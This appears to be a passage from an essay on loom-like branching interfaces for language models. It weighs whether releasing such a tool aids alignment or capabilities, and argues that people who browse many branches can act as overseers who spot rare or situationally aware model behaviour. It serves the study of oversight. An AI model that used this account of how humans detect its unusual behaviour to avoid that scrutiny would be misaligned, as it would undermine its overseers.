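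The draft quotes Claude, Anthropic's AI model, objecting that researchers who see a more capable AI may decide to build something even more powerful, and that many who already believe in the danger work on capabilities anyway. The draft's author couldn't find a good answer to these objections.

In the comments, Tamsin Leake argued that publicity does more harm by attracting people who want to build powerful AI than good by frightening others, because a single strong enough project could be fatal. Leake preferred to keep such knowledge mostly among people who had thought carefully about the risks. The author replied that the hidden abilities would come out eventually, and that society would then face them unprepared. Leake agreed that this was inevitable but wanted to delay it to leave more time for safety work.

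The author conceded that good tools allow experiments with unpredictable results. For example, someone discovered chain of thought by playing with a model, and about four years later it became part of o1's training. The author planned to look further into how much a powerful interface helps each kind of research, but thought the decision to release the tool shouldn't depend on a precise estimate of that balance, because the tool should overwhelmingly favor alignment research.

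Both sides assume that the interface makes a large difference. If it does, publishing it could both alert the public and help developers, and it is hard to predict which effect would be larger. Loom-like tools have a small following, which suggests that releasing another would have a modest effect either way. Publishing a large collection of users' choices could have a larger effect, because other developers could train on it directly.

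### Branching as practice in oversight

Janus makes a more positive claim for these tools, calling cyborgs "the most powerful human overseers". Janus argues that people who spend hours exploring a model's continuations learn what it normally does, so they quickly notice when it does something else. Janus's examples from experience are the loss of variety in tuned models and signs that a model had inferred facts about its own situation.

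Branching helps users find rare behavior. If a model does something strange in 5% of its continuations, a user who reads one answer has a 5% chance of seeing it, while a user who reads 20 has a 64% chance. A program can sample far more than 20, but it needs some description of what counts as strange, whereas a person may notice something nobody thought to test for.

Janus has continued this kind of work with others at Anima Labs, a nonprofit research institute. *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026), based on a discussion in November 2025, describes how its members study models through close interaction and take what the models write about themselves seriously as evidence. The article argues that without such work, nobody would have noticed the unusual personality of Claude 3 Opus or tried to explain it.

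That is hard to confirm, since many other people used the same model. The article also reports that critics accuse these researchers of confirmation bias. Someone who steers a conversation for hours helps create what they find in it, so someone who didn't choose the branches should check any striking result. Independent researchers have trouble checking more deeply because, according to Anima Labs, the effects that interest them appear only in very large models, whose internals are expensive to study.

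Human attention also limits oversight. A person can learn a lot about one model by reading a few branches carefully, but can't follow thousands of agents. Even so, Gwern's worry that people lose their skills when a machine does the choosing is some reason to keep practicing branch selection. Regularly comparing branches at least shows people alternatives the model could have written, which they wouldn't see if they only approved finished answers.
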